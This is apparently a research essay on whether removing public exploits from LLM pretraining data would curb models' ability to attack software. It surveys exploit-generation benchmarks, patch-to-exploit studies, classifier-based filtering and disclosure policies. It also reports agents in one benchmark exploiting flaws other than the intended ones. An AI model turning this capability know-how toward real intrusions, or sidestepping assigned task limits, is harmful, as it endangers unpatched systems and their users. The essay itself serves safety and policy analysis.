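### A library for trusted users

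*Deep Ignorance* bases a proposal on the open-book result. A company that keeps its model's weights private could train the model without dual-use material, store that material in a separate library, and give the model access to it only when helping trusted users, such as verified security firms. The model's ability to use what it reads undermines the filter elsewhere, but here it would keep the model useful to legitimate experts.

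This design is attractive for information that is hard to get, because the company can change who has access without retraining the model and can keep a record of what the model consulted. It works only if untrusted users cannot supply the same material themselves, but they can paste a public exploit, such as a Metasploit module, into the conversation.

The company could block exploit sites in the model's search tool, much as OpenAI planned to block pages with known answers when it tested deep research. But OpenAI had a limited set of challenges whose solutions it could identify. Blocking all public exploits would require finding copies, translations, forum posts and partial explanations across the whole web, and recognising exploits that users pasted in, perhaps disguised. A classifier that could do all of that reliably would also protect an unfiltered model, at least against requests that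 involve existing exploits.

As an alternative to a library, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for people the developer trusts. The developer could make the second model by training the filtered one further on the missing material, rather than starting from scratch. Unlike a library, this would also give trusted users whatever practised skill a model cannot pick up from reading.

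*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to get both models from a single training run. The method confines knowledge of the sensitive subject to certain weights, which the developer can delete to make the public version. When the researchers separated the knowledge strictly, the full version never became very good at the sensitive subject. A looser separation produced a more capable full version, and deletion still removed most of the biology knowledge. The loss of ability was equivalent to losing 88% of the training computation, compared with 95% for ordinary filtering. Neither form of separation stops an untrusted user from giving the public version an exploit to read.

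## Does training on public exploits teach more than the exploits themselves?

Training on thousands of old exploits may teach a model how to exploit flaws in general, including flaws that nobody has written about. A search can retrieve individual exploits but not that general skill, and an exploit in the prompt helps only a model that is able to use it. Defenders of filtering can therefore give a strong reply to the argument that public exploits are easy to find by searching.

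### Reading and practice

Training on public exploits plausibly teaches more than the exploits themselves because of how models learn. In pretraining, a model can predict the middle of an exploit better if it has worked out what the earlier lines gained for the attacker. Exploits for different software often follow a similar plan. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues) describes exploitation as a progression from a small flaw, through steadily greater control of the program, to an outcome such as running the attacker's own code. A model that has seen this progression thousands of times might apply it to new software, much as a chess player who has studied thousands of games plays better in new positions.

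If training on public exploits teaches more than the exploits themselves, a filtered model should do worse than an unfiltered one on a flaw disclosed after both finished training. It should do worse even with every relevant web page in its prompt.

But people also learn chess by playing, and some chess programs have become stronger than any human by playing against themselves, without studying human games. Models also practice after pretraining, through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Exploits suit this method because they are easy to check. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Sean Heelan points out that an exploit lets you do something you shouldn't be able to do, so you can test it by running it and then trying to do that thing.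 Heelan is writing about agents that search for exploits on request, but the point also applies to practice tasks. A developer can build those from vulnerable software and an automatic check, without using any published exploits.

Ordinary text may also teach much of the skill. Source code teaches a model how programs use memory, and millions of bug reports and fixes teach it what mistakes look like. A filter on exploits would leave all of that text in the training data.

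The two sides disagree about one quantity. Write *S(g, e)* for the success rate of a model with general ability *g*, where *e* is 1 if the model trained on public exploits and 0 if a filter removed them. The success that the filter takes away is then

*S(g, 1) − S(g, 0)*

If better models learn more from the exploits in their training data, this difference grows as *g* rises, and filtering becomes more useful over time. If better models can work out what the exploits would have taught them, the difference shrinks towards zero. Nearly all published results concern *S(g, 1)*, because nearly every model has presumably been trained on the public exploits.

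### What extra attack material taught small models

In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) added security text to a model's training rather than filtering it out. They used it to continue pretraining Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters that had already been trained on 36 trillion tokens.

Most of that text came from the web. The team ran a classifier over a public collection of about 15 trillion tokens and picked out 125 million documents on cybersecurity, or 89.8 billion tokens. These documents make up about 0.6% of the collection, and only some of their content is exploits. The team mixed in general educational text, removed near-duplicates, and stopped training early, after 11.7 billion tokens, to save computation. They also curated 28,637 documents, about 150 million tokens. The offensive part of this set contained 4,032 documents (37.8 million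 tokens) of penetration-testing write-ups, guides to hacking techniques, collections of attack payloads and tutorials. Another 700 million tokens came from other trusted security sites.

| Text added to Qwen3-8B-Base | Questions on offensive skills | All of RedSage's own questions | Nine other security tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 84.2% | 80.8% |
| Web text | 88.8% | 84.9% | 82.7% |
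| Curated text | 88.8% | 85.2% | 84.5% |
| Both | 88.7% | 85.1% | 84.6% |

The extra training added about half a percentage point on offensive skills. The gain on the nine other tests was larger, but two of them account for four fifths of it. In one, the model has to match a vulnerability to the general type of weakness behind it, and the other is a multiple-choice test on vulnerabilities. The curated set included reference frameworks from MITRE and similar bodies, so the model may have improved by learning those frameworks better.

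All of these tests measure knowledge, and none required the model to break into anything. RedSage's 30,000 multiple-choice questions came from the same curated documents that the model trained on. Suryanto and colleagues compared web text with curated text, but the comparison doesn't separate the attack material from the manuals and reference works.

The finished RedSage assistant, which also trained on 266,000 simulated conversations about security, scored 5.4 points above the standard Qwen3-8B assistant on the nine outside tests. It scored 88.5% on offensive skills. Qwen3-32B, a model from the same family with none of this extra training, scored 89.0%, so making the model four times as large raised this score slightly more than the security training did.

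RedSage is weak evidence for or against the skill argument. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 88.2% on offensive skills before the extra training, presumably because its 36 trillion training tokens already contained plenty of public attack material. The effect of adding more is therefore weak evidence of what a model would lose if it had never been trained on any.

Chen, Li and colleagues at Cisco (2026) addressed the question more directly in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* by training a model on exploits themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on more than 4,500 CVEs paired with code from Exploit-DB, then asked it to write exploits for 68 CVEs that were not in the training set. GPT-5.2 compared each answer with the published exploit and scored it out of 26.

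| Type of flaw | Test CVEs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote code execution (the attacker runs programs on the machine) | 46 | 6.58 | 9.38 |
| Path traversal (the attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder) | 22 | 13.53 | 10.18 |

The remote code execution score rose 42.5%, but it includes credit for qualities that an attacker may not want. The largest part of the gain, 0.87 points, came from avoiding destructive side effects. Accuracy in targeting the flaw rose only from 0.77 to 1.03 out of 5. Nobody ran the exploits, so it is unknown whether any of them worked. An unmodified Qwen3-30B still scored higher, at 10.44.

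Qwen3-8B may have learned mostly from a stronger model rather than from the public exploits. Chen and colleagues found Exploit-DB's code too incomplete and noisy to use directly, so they had the stronger model rewrite it and add explanations of its reasoning, which were on average about four times as long as the finished answers. The old exploits still contributed something, because the stronger model wrote better training examples when it could consult the published code.

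The model's decline on path traversal is hard to reconcile with the view that reading exploits teaches exploitation. Chen and colleagues suggest that path traversal relies more on memorised patterns, while remote code execution requires longer reasoning. If so, training on thousands of public exploits improved the model's reasoning and damaged its recall. We would expect roughly that result if the useful part of the training data was the stronger model's reasoning.

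### A model without the practice tasks

Leading models are far better at exploitation than Qwen3-8B, and results from one of them roughly indicate how much practice on cybersecurity tasks adds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company did not deliberately train the model on such tasks, and attributes its skill to general improvements. Anthropic compared it with Claude Mythos 5, its strongest cyber model at the time, and the older Opus 4.8, with safeguards off.

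The tests separate finding flaws from exploiting them. In the OSS-Fuzz test, the model received about 830 starting points in fully patched open-source software and had to find a flaw in each, then get as far towards an exploit as it could. In the Firefox 147 test, it was given crashes found by an earlier Claude model and had to turn one into an exploit that read a secret file. It had 250 attempts and attacked only the browser's JavaScript engine, without its usual sandbox. Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whole attacks with many dependent stages.

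| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 found flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 but turned far fewer of them into exploits. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents this gap as deliberate. Yet even without targeted practice, Opus 5 evidently became much better at attacks than its predecessor, scoring 52.4% on Firefox compared with 8.8%. That gain is larger than Mythos 5's lead over Opus 5.

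The gap narrowed further when the task was to attack a whole network. The UK's AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated networks, or cyber ranges, and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at attacking small, weakly secured company networks that it already had access to. It completed one range in eight of ten attempts. On a second, which had basic defences such as antivirus software, it reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. It did not finish the third, an industrial control system that only Mythos Preview had completed. AISI builds its ranges around common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, and nobody was defending them, so writing a difficult new exploit may matter less there than planning and persistence.

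Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 does not isolate the effect of practice, because the two models also differ in other ways. General ability alone can apparently make a large difference. According to Anthropic, neither Opus 5 nor Claude Sonnet 5 had targeted cyber training, yet Opus 5 produced 99 full exploits on ExploitBench and Sonnet 5 produced none. The comparison also does not establish that Mythos 5 practised on attacks. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview, an earlier model, to exploit software. They write that the ability "emerged" from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at fixing flaws. Mythos Preview still produced 181 working exploits in a Firefox 147 test on which Opus 4.6 had produced two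 in several hundred attempts.

Other observers describe a similar pattern. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits. The Decoder reports that AISI, after testing GPT-5.5, also saw attack skills emerging as a by-product of better programming and autonomy. The later Mythos 5.1 has kept the Mythos line's advantage, according to Anthropic, which reports that it substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests Anthropic ran.

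Leaving out practice tasks is also different from filtering pretraining data. Anthropic trained Opus 5 on public web text and says it cleaned and filtered the data, but does not describe removing exploits. Opus 5's training data probably included much the same exploits as Mythos 5's. Opus 5's knowledge cutoff was May 2026, three months after Mozilla fixed the flaws used in the Firefox test, so its training data may even have included information about those flaws.

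If both models read the same public exploits, those exploits cannot explain why Opus 5 succeeded in 52.4% of its Firefox attempts and the other model in 88.4%. They also cannot explain the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, since the supply of public exploits did not grow 90-fold between them. In the notation used earlier, *g* rose while *e* stayed at 1. The comparison doesn't show whether Opus 5 would have reached 52.4% with *e* at 0. Both models might have needed to read exploits, even if doing so doesn't explain the difference between them.

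### Exploits made from a patch or a crash

A model doesn't need a public exploit for a flaw if it can write one from other public information. The N-day study by Xiao and colleagues is the clearest demonstration. It tested what models can do with a Windows patch and with 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine from early 2026. For each Firefox fix, the researchers gave the models the source code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. They withheld the original bug report and the test that Mozilla's developers had written for the fix, and the models had no internet access.

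Within three attempts per flaw, Opus 4.5 triggered 2 of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 triggered 11, and Mythos Preview triggered 14. Mythos Preview then built eight working exploits in about 12 hours, while Opus 4.8 built two. Mythos Preview was also more reliable. Given 50 attempts at each flaw, it triggered seven flaws on every attempt, while Opus 4.8 did so for only one.

The Windows half was harder because the models had to work without source code. Mythos Preview took full control through 8 of the 21 flaws. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and took full control through one that Microsoft had put in its lowest category.

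Memorization could explain some of the Firefox results, because the fixes had been public for at least 90 days. The Windows flaws were too recent to be in any of the models' training data, so the models could not have memorized them.

These models worked from patches, which no exploit filter would remove. Software companies have to publish patches so that people can install them, and patches for new flaws will appear after a model's training has finished. Mozilla's fixes appear in its public source code before users receive them, a median of 19 days earlier for the flaws in this study. An attacker with a capable model can therefore start work before most Firefox users can install the patch, and before anyone has published an exploit that a filter could remove.

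Filtering public exploits might still have made a difference. Mythos Preview had no exploit for these flaws, but it had presumably read thousands of exploits for others. Turning a crash into full control of Windows requires getting past several layers of protection, and a model might have learned how from old attacks. In several attempts, Opus 4.8 obtained most of the pieces it needed but could not combine them. If it had read the same material as Mythos Preview, that material was not enough to gain full control, though it may still have been necessary.

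Heelan's experiment gives this answer some support. Heelan built agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and asked them to exploit a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program for running JavaScript. One of Heelan's agents had found the flaw, so no exploit for it existed in any training set or on any website. Heelan added modern protections and set six scenarios, and the agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits between them. GPT-5.2 completed all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 completed four, usually in less than an hour and for around $30 a run. The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 just over three hours.

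According to Heelan, however, the agents defeated the protections through known gaps that human exploit writers also use, and only the overall combination was new. Heelan could not find GPT-5.2's approach to the hardest scenario online, but suspected that professionals already knew it. Heelan also warns that QuickJS is far smaller and simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox. Heelan does not say whether the agents could search the web.

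A wide filter might remove knowledge of those gaps. Ben-Moshe's 2023 proposal covered techniques for getting past defences as well as individual exploits. A narrower filter that deleted Exploit-DB and Metasploit but left conference talks, academic papers and textbooks would probably leave most of the techniques in the data, because a technique used in one exploit is usually explained somewhere else. General techniques are also much easier to look up than an exploit for an obscure product, since there are fewer of them and people have written about them at length, although looking up a gap doesn't provide practice in using it.

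*ExploitGym* provides the largest set of results. Wang and colleagues collected 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. For each one, an agent received the source code, a description, and an input that triggered the flaw, and had two hours to write an exploit that captured a secret. A second agent rejected the exploit if it reproduced a known public one or used a different flaw.

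With standard protections off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54, and none of the other models tested succeeded on more than 15. Mythos Preview captured the secret in another 69 tasks and GPT-5.5 in another 90, but the reviewer rejected the routes they used. In most of the cases like these that Wang and colleagues read, the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the intended one. In a few, the agent had decided that the intended flaw wouldn't work and looked for another.

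Copying explains little of this success. Complete exploits are not available for many of the flaws, and GPT-5.4 exploited one that Google's automated testing reported after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model had only a five-line demonstration that crashed a debugging version of V8 and caused an error message in the normal version. Turning that into an exploit took 71 minutes and cost $15.80.

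Standard defences stopped most of the attacks. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with these defences on, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21, GPT-5.4's from 54 to 3, and the other models' to zero. The remaining attacks got past the defences with techniques that researchers had already described publicly, as in Heelan's experiment. The models more likely remembered these techniques than reinvented them, though nobody tested which. If training on descriptions of old attacks gives models a skill that matters, it probably matters most against software with its defences on. Real targets usually have them on, so this possible benefit of a filter is worth taking seriously.

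When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview kept adding exploits throughout. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi notes a similar pattern in Anthropic's results on this benchmark, where Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit but fell behind with a six-hour one. A model that lacked essential knowledge would probably struggle from the start. Falling behind later looks more like difficulty sustaining long work, and a model could learn to sustain it from many kinds of long task unrelated to security.

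### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have pretrained the same model with and without exploit material and tested how well each version could exploit software. *Deep Ignorance* made this kind of comparison for biology. The other open studies of pretraining filters that it discusses used smaller models (fewer than 2 billion parameters) and mostly concerned toxic or harmful text.

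Model size makes the effect of filtering exploits especially hard to test. A model of about 7 billion parameters can answer multiple-choice questions about biology well enough for a filter to make a visible difference. Qwen3-8B, which is slightly larger, scored less than 1 out of 5 for aiming its exploits at the right flaw, and the far stronger GLM-5.1 succeeded on only 4 of the 898 tasks in *ExploitGym*. If an academic team trained one small model on data with exploits and another on data without them, both would probably score close to zero, and the team couldn't tell whether the filter worked. Only a few companies can afford to pretrain two versions of a model capable enough to show a difference.

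Such a company would do best to train four versions of its model, with and without public exploits and with and without practice tasks. It could then test each version, with and without a search tool, on flaws disclosed after training. The Windows patches used by Xiao and colleagues would suit this well, because success is easy to verify and the models cannot have memorized the answers. If the filtered version did as well as the unfiltered one after the same practice, training on old exploits would have added nothing beyond what practice taught. If it still did worse even with search, that would give defenders of filtering the evidence they now lack.

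Until somebody runs that test, the most reasonable guess is that deleting individual exploits would reduce a leading model's skill only slightly. The largest improvements came between models that had probably read the same exploits, and the strongest models can work from a patch or a crash. The case for a wider filter, which also removes techniques for defeating protections, is less settled. Such a filter would probably have the most effect on a model like Opus 5, whose developer had also left out the practice tasks, because practice on working targets could teach a model much of what the filter removed.

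## Could a filter target only new or unpublished techniques?

A developer could leave Metasploit and Exploit-DB in the training data and remove only the techniques that few people know. This looks like the best place to filter under the formula for marginal value, because the baseline for an unpublished technique is very low. A search finds no exploit, Metasploit has no module, and rival models weren't trained on it. Anthropic's jailbreak scale follows the same reasoning, giving a high score for finding Log4Shell in 2021 and zero for finding it now.

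A narrow filter would also do little harm to defenders. Penetration testers, students and people deciding what to patch work mostly with well-known attacks, which the model would still be trained on.

In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who leads attack simulation at the company, says that a few years ago, a less experienced attacker who read about a new technique still had to set up a lab and debug many failures. Defenders could use that delay, but Fussell thinks that models trained on researchers' write-ups are removing it.

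### What is unpublished is not in a web crawl

AI developers don't need a filter to keep unpublished techniques out of pretraining data, because a crawl of the public web doesn't contain them. Fussell expects more techniques to go unpublished as researchers move their best work to invite-only chat groups, partly to keep it out of training data. Some conference speakers already describe a technique without releasing the full code. This shift would hurt beginners and companies that build detections from public research.

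Scarce material can still reach a model by other routes. For most of these routes, a filter is a worse remedy than a delay or an access rule that limits who may use the material and for what.

| Route into training | Remedy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Private data under licence | Access rule | The developer chooses what to buy and which models to train on it |
| Embargoed vulnerability reports | Access rule | Whoever holds the reports can forbid training on them |
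| The developer's own exploit transcripts | Access rule, then delay | They become less dangerous once users install the fixes |
| Practice environments | Access rule | The model learns by attempting tasks, so there is no document to delete |
| Obscure or short-lived posts | Filter | A crawler may copy them before anyone notices |
| Exploits published before most systems have the patch | Delay | The danger falls as organisations install it |

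The security company Alias Robotics trains its own models on private attack data and already licenses that data to others. It collects the data in 123 countries using honeypots, which are decoy machines that record attacks, and other sensors. The data could include attacks that no researcher has written about. A buyer could filter it with a classifier, but a contract that limited its use to certain models would be simpler.

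Bug bounty platforms hold reports of flaws that nobody has fixed yet. When HackerOne launched automated testing agents, researchers asked whether the company had trained the agents on their submissions. According to SC Media's *HackerOne clarifies AI training stance amid researcher concerns*, HackerOne's chief executive replied that the company trains no generative models on such reports, and two other platforms, Intigriti and Bugcrowd, have similar policies. Singh and Prins (2026), in *Responsible AI at HackerOne*, say that HackerOne's AI suppliers, including Anthropic, may not keep the data or train on it. If everyone complies, these policies work better than a filter, because the reports never enter the training data and no classifier has to recognise them.

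AI companies may now hold the largest stock of unpublished flaws. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities found by Claude models to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, and knew of patches for only 629. Some of the other 4,458 may be false alarms, since Anthropic sent many reports without an outside check. But outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, and tens of thousands of candidates had yet to be reviewed. OpenAI also uses AI tools to look for flaws in other people's software, under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025). A transcript of a model finding and exploiting one of these flaws would be excellent training material that hardly anyone else has. Keeping such transcripts out of training until most users have the fix would probably be more effective than searching the web for novel posts.

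Practice environments raise a similar problem. Bugcrowd (2026) sells hundreds of thousands of them, each with real vulnerable software and automatic scoring, and says that leading AI developers already use them. It builds them only from flaws in open-source software, without customer data. The flaws may be well known, but a model that succeeds could write an exploit that nobody has published, and training would then reinforce whatever it did. A pretraining filter doesn't affect this, so the developer has to decide whether to use the tasks at all, as Anthropic did when it left them out of Opus 5's training.

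For exploits that do become public, delaying publication is more useful than delaying training. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which sets a policy for flaws reported from January 2027, the company will generally wait 30 days after a patch is available before publishing full technical details. That delay slows every attacker, including those who use a search engine or a competitor's model, whereas waiting to train on a published exploit slows only attackers who rely on what that one model learned in training.

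### One vulnerability under four rules

A developer could still try to filter scarce exploits out of its web data. It would need a rule for which exploits to admit, based on their date, their rarity, whether organisations have patched the flaw, or whether the technique is new. A flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, shows how much the choice of rule matters.

The researcher Dinh Ho Anh Khoa demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May 2025. According to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint*, Microsoft notified selected security companies on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and attackers were exploiting SharePoint servers by 7 July. The patch Microsoft released that month did not fully fix the problem. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates its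 public warning to 19 July and says that one group went on to install ransomware. The attacks combined a flaw that let an attacker pose as someone else with one that let the attacker run code on the server.

The thresholds below are invented.

| Rule for admitting an exploit | When a SharePoint exploit would enter the training data |
|---|---|
| Date: a year has passed since the public warning | July 2026 |
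| Rarity: at least 1,000 web pages discuss the flaw | Probably within days or weeks of the warning |
| Patch status: a patch exists | July 2025, while the first patch was still inadequate |
| Patch status: 90% of servers have a complete fix | Unknown without a reliable count of patched servers |
| Technique: the general method is already well known | As soon as somebody published it |

The date rule is the easiest to apply. It gives the model an earlier knowledge cutoff for exploits than for everything else. But any fixed period will be too long for some products and too short for others, because organisations patch Microsoft's products far faster than Linux or SAP. The developer also has to decide which event starts the period, and for SharePoint the contest and the public warning were two months apart.

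A filter that excluded rare exploits, using rarity as a measure of how close they are to being unpublished, would have worked badly for the SharePoint flaw. The flaw became famous because criminals were using it, so the filter would have admitted exploits for it at about the most dangerous moment, while still excluding exploits for obscure products that hardly anyone attacks.

A model is also less likely to remember rare text. *Hubble* (2025) compares language models trained with and without added passages, such as biographies and extracts from books. How well the models memorised sensitive text depended on how often it appeared relative to the size of the training data, and they could forget it if it didn't appear again. *Memory Dial* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ordinary training text. Its standard model had an average error of 32.4 when completing common sequences and 36.8 on rare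 ones, where lower means better recall.

However, *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that the documents with the rarest words were typically the most memorised. One of the 260,000 training samples was a string of Japanese words, which the model could reproduce in full from a single token. An exploit full of unusual code might be memorised for the same reason. So a developer can't assume that a rare post is harmless because the model saw it only once, but rarity is still a poor guide to which posts to remove.

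Patch status is closer to what matters, because an N-day exploit does harm only where the flaw is still open. But data on patch status is hard to get, and Anthropic warns that a patch from a project's maintainers may not be widely installed. Good public feeds do cover attacks, and Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends using CISA's list of exploited flaws and then EPSS scores to decide what to patch first. An AI developer could exclude exploits for every flaw on CISA's list, but attackers keep using some flaws for years, so this rule would indefinitely exclude some of the best-known exploits, which anyone can find.

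A filter for new techniques would let the SharePoint exploit through immediately, since impersonation and remote code execution are both familiar kinds of attack. It would exclude something like a new way around a memory protection. Excluding that is useful because it can work against many programs until somebody redesigns the protection, whereas a patch usually closes one flaw. But somebody has to judge what is new, and even experts may not know, as Heelan found with GPT-5.2's hardest exploit.

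### Novelty expires, but the model stays the same

All of these rules depend on facts that change, but a developer applies a pretraining filter once, when it assembles the training data. React2Shell went from a private report to a Metasploit module in less than a week, much less time than it takes to train, test and release a large model.

Suppose a developer finishes filtering its training data in January, having removed a technique that only a few people have described. In February somebody publishes a complete exploit, and in June the developer releases the model. By then attackers can find the exploit without the model, so the filter prevents little or no harm, but defenders have a model that doesn't recognise a common attack. The developer can correct this by training the model further on the missing material.

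The opposite mistake is harder to correct. If the developer includes a post that looks unimportant in the training data and somebody later discovers that its technique works against thousands of products, the developer cannot reliably remove it from the model. A cautious developer would therefore exclude anything that might become dangerous, and the filter would no longer be narrow. Safeguards that operate while people use the model, such as blocking certain requests, don't have this problem because the developer can change them the same day.

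### Would recent public flaws be a better target?

Ben-Moshe took almost the opposite position in the discussion of the 2023 proposal. If a filter has to be narrow, it makes sense to remove the details of specific vulnerabilities from the past few years, even though they are public. They help attackers exploit unpatched systems, but programmers don't need them to write safe code. Many common vulnerabilities are ordinary bugs, which a model can learn to avoid without studying particular attacks. Programmers have even less use for ways around the protections in compilers and operating systems, because those protections work without their involvement.

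This proposal is more practical than a novelty filter because the material is in the web crawl and much of it carries a CVE number. It also targets flaws that attackers use. Many newly exploited flaws are over a year old, so descriptions of them could have been in a model's training data before its release. During a test, GPT-6 Astra fell back on a V8 flaw it remembered, which is the kind of knowledge such a filter might remove.

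Ben-Moshe acknowledged that filtering might make models worse at safe coding, because they learn slowly and might need many specific examples to understand a general type of bug. Ben-Moshe expected this effect to be insignificant but offered no measurement, and suggested testing filtered models on benchmarks for secure code. Filtering could also have the opposite effect, since a model trained on fewer examples of vulnerable code might write such code less often.

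The greater harm is to defenders who don't write code. Someone checking whether a patch worked or writing a rule to detect an attack needs the recent details that Ben-Moshe would remove. They can supply those details through search, although attackers can do the same.

The filter would also miss the newest flaws, which usually appear after a released model's knowledge cutoff. In the first weeks after an N-day is disclosed, when the most systems are unpatched, the filtered and unfiltered models would both have to read about the flaw or work from the patch. The filter would only help with flaws that are old enough to be in the training data and still unpatched on many machines. There are many of these, but search is a good substitute for remembering the famous ones. Ben-Moshe's target is better than novel techniques, mainly because it exists in the data, but filtering it probably still adds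 little when the model has search.

### Could a classifier find the right passages?

Any narrow filter has to separate the material it removes from very similar material it keeps. The most precise method so far comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, in which Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried to remove medicine from a model's training data while keeping biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous abilities because they could not afford to train models large enough to show those abilities.

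To get examples of medical tokens, they first used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can describe, and picked out 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, and the label could spread to neighbouring tokens to cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter". They then trained a small classifier on these labels. It read the text in both directions because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or computer security, depending on the words around it.

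Rathi and Radford tried two ways of using the classifier's results. The first left the medical tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them. The second also replaced those tokens with a placeholder. They trained models of between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and replacing the tokens had the larger effect. The biggest model trained this way was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they deleted whole documents instead, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly worse in biology, and no worse in other subjects. Filtering was also more effective on larger models.

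These strong results show that a developer can cut one subject out of text that mixes it with others. For example, they could remove a paragraph of attack code from a security textbook and keep the explanation of safe programming. But when the team deliberately added errors to the classifier's labels, even a small increase made the filter much weaker. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but this somewhat reduces the model's other abilities.

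A classifier would probably make more errors on exploits than on medicine. Medical writing has a distinctive vocabulary, while an exploit uses much the same commands as ordinary software. The medical classifier also only had to identify text about medicine, which is easier than identifying text that teaches a skill. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some influential tokens might escape because they don't look relevant. Tokens in a passage about debugging a crash could be among them.

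Novelty is even harder to detect, because a description of a technique reads the same on the day somebody discovers it and five years later. However precise the classifier is, the developer would have to combine it with rules based on dates, page counts or patch records, and the filter would then have the problems of those rules too.

Another of their tests suggests that a model trained without exploits would be hard to train to refuse only questions about new techniques, because it might have trouble telling them from old ones. After being trained to refuse medical questions, the model with hidden tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. It could apparently tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. But filtered models struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, which were both part of the medical material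 filtered from their training.

Other evidence favours broad filters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviews the research and concludes that filtering a whole field of science or engineering can produce lasting safeguards, while filtering niche scientific topics does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Neither conclusion comes from tests on exploits, but there is good reason to expect the same for them, because a model can fill a small gap from related material, as Shumailov and colleagues argued with their tiger example.

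Rathi and Radford say larger models might also learn a technique from the few examples that a filter misses, or from examples provided by search. They still see some value in filtering, because a model that lacked the knowledge would have to reason about the forbidden subject at length, which would give a monitoring system more text in which to spot misuse.

### Restricting data before it is public

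Biologists have proposed restricting scarce data at an earlier stage. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter access controls at each level. The vast majority of biological data falls under Level 0, which carries no restrictions. Level 4 covers data that could teach a model how variants of potential pandemic viruses become more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity. At the upper levels, researchers would send their code to a secure computing centre and take away only results that staff had checked. An independent board would write the rules, and scientists could appeal its decisions.

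The proposal applies only to newly created data, so nobody would have to withdraw data that is already public. Jaime Yassif of NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also favours managing access to the large datasets that researchers will produce in the coming years. The proposal mainly targets specialised biological models. One of its authors told Axios that the concern was not the standard versions of ChatGPT and Claude (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026).

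Some evidence suggests that withholding data works for those models. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, Evo 2 then did poorly on tasks involving human viruses, and further training on such viruses improved its performance. They caution that the levels would need revision if models could learn the dangerous properties from more general data. Models already seem able to learn to exploit software from more general data, since they have attacked flaws for which no exploit existed.

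The comparison also fails because anyone with a computer and a capable model can try to produce an exploit, whereas functional data about viruses takes laboratories, money and expertise to produce. Controlling the few places that produce such data could therefore restrict its supply.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the objection that openness may matter most when the case for restriction looks strongest. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, so that scientists could share data quickly. A similar exception for software would cover React2Shell and the SharePoint flaw as soon as attacks began, because defenders needed the details. The exception would therefore release the exploits that are most important to exclude with a filter on recent flaws.

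Microsoft's restrictions are a closer precedent. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), it gives security companies early details of vulnerabilities, and sometimes PoC code, so they can prepare defences before the monthly patches. The SharePoint attacks began the day Microsoft sent the last of its three notifications, and it investigated whether a partner had leaked the information. The timing suggests a leak but doesn't prove one.

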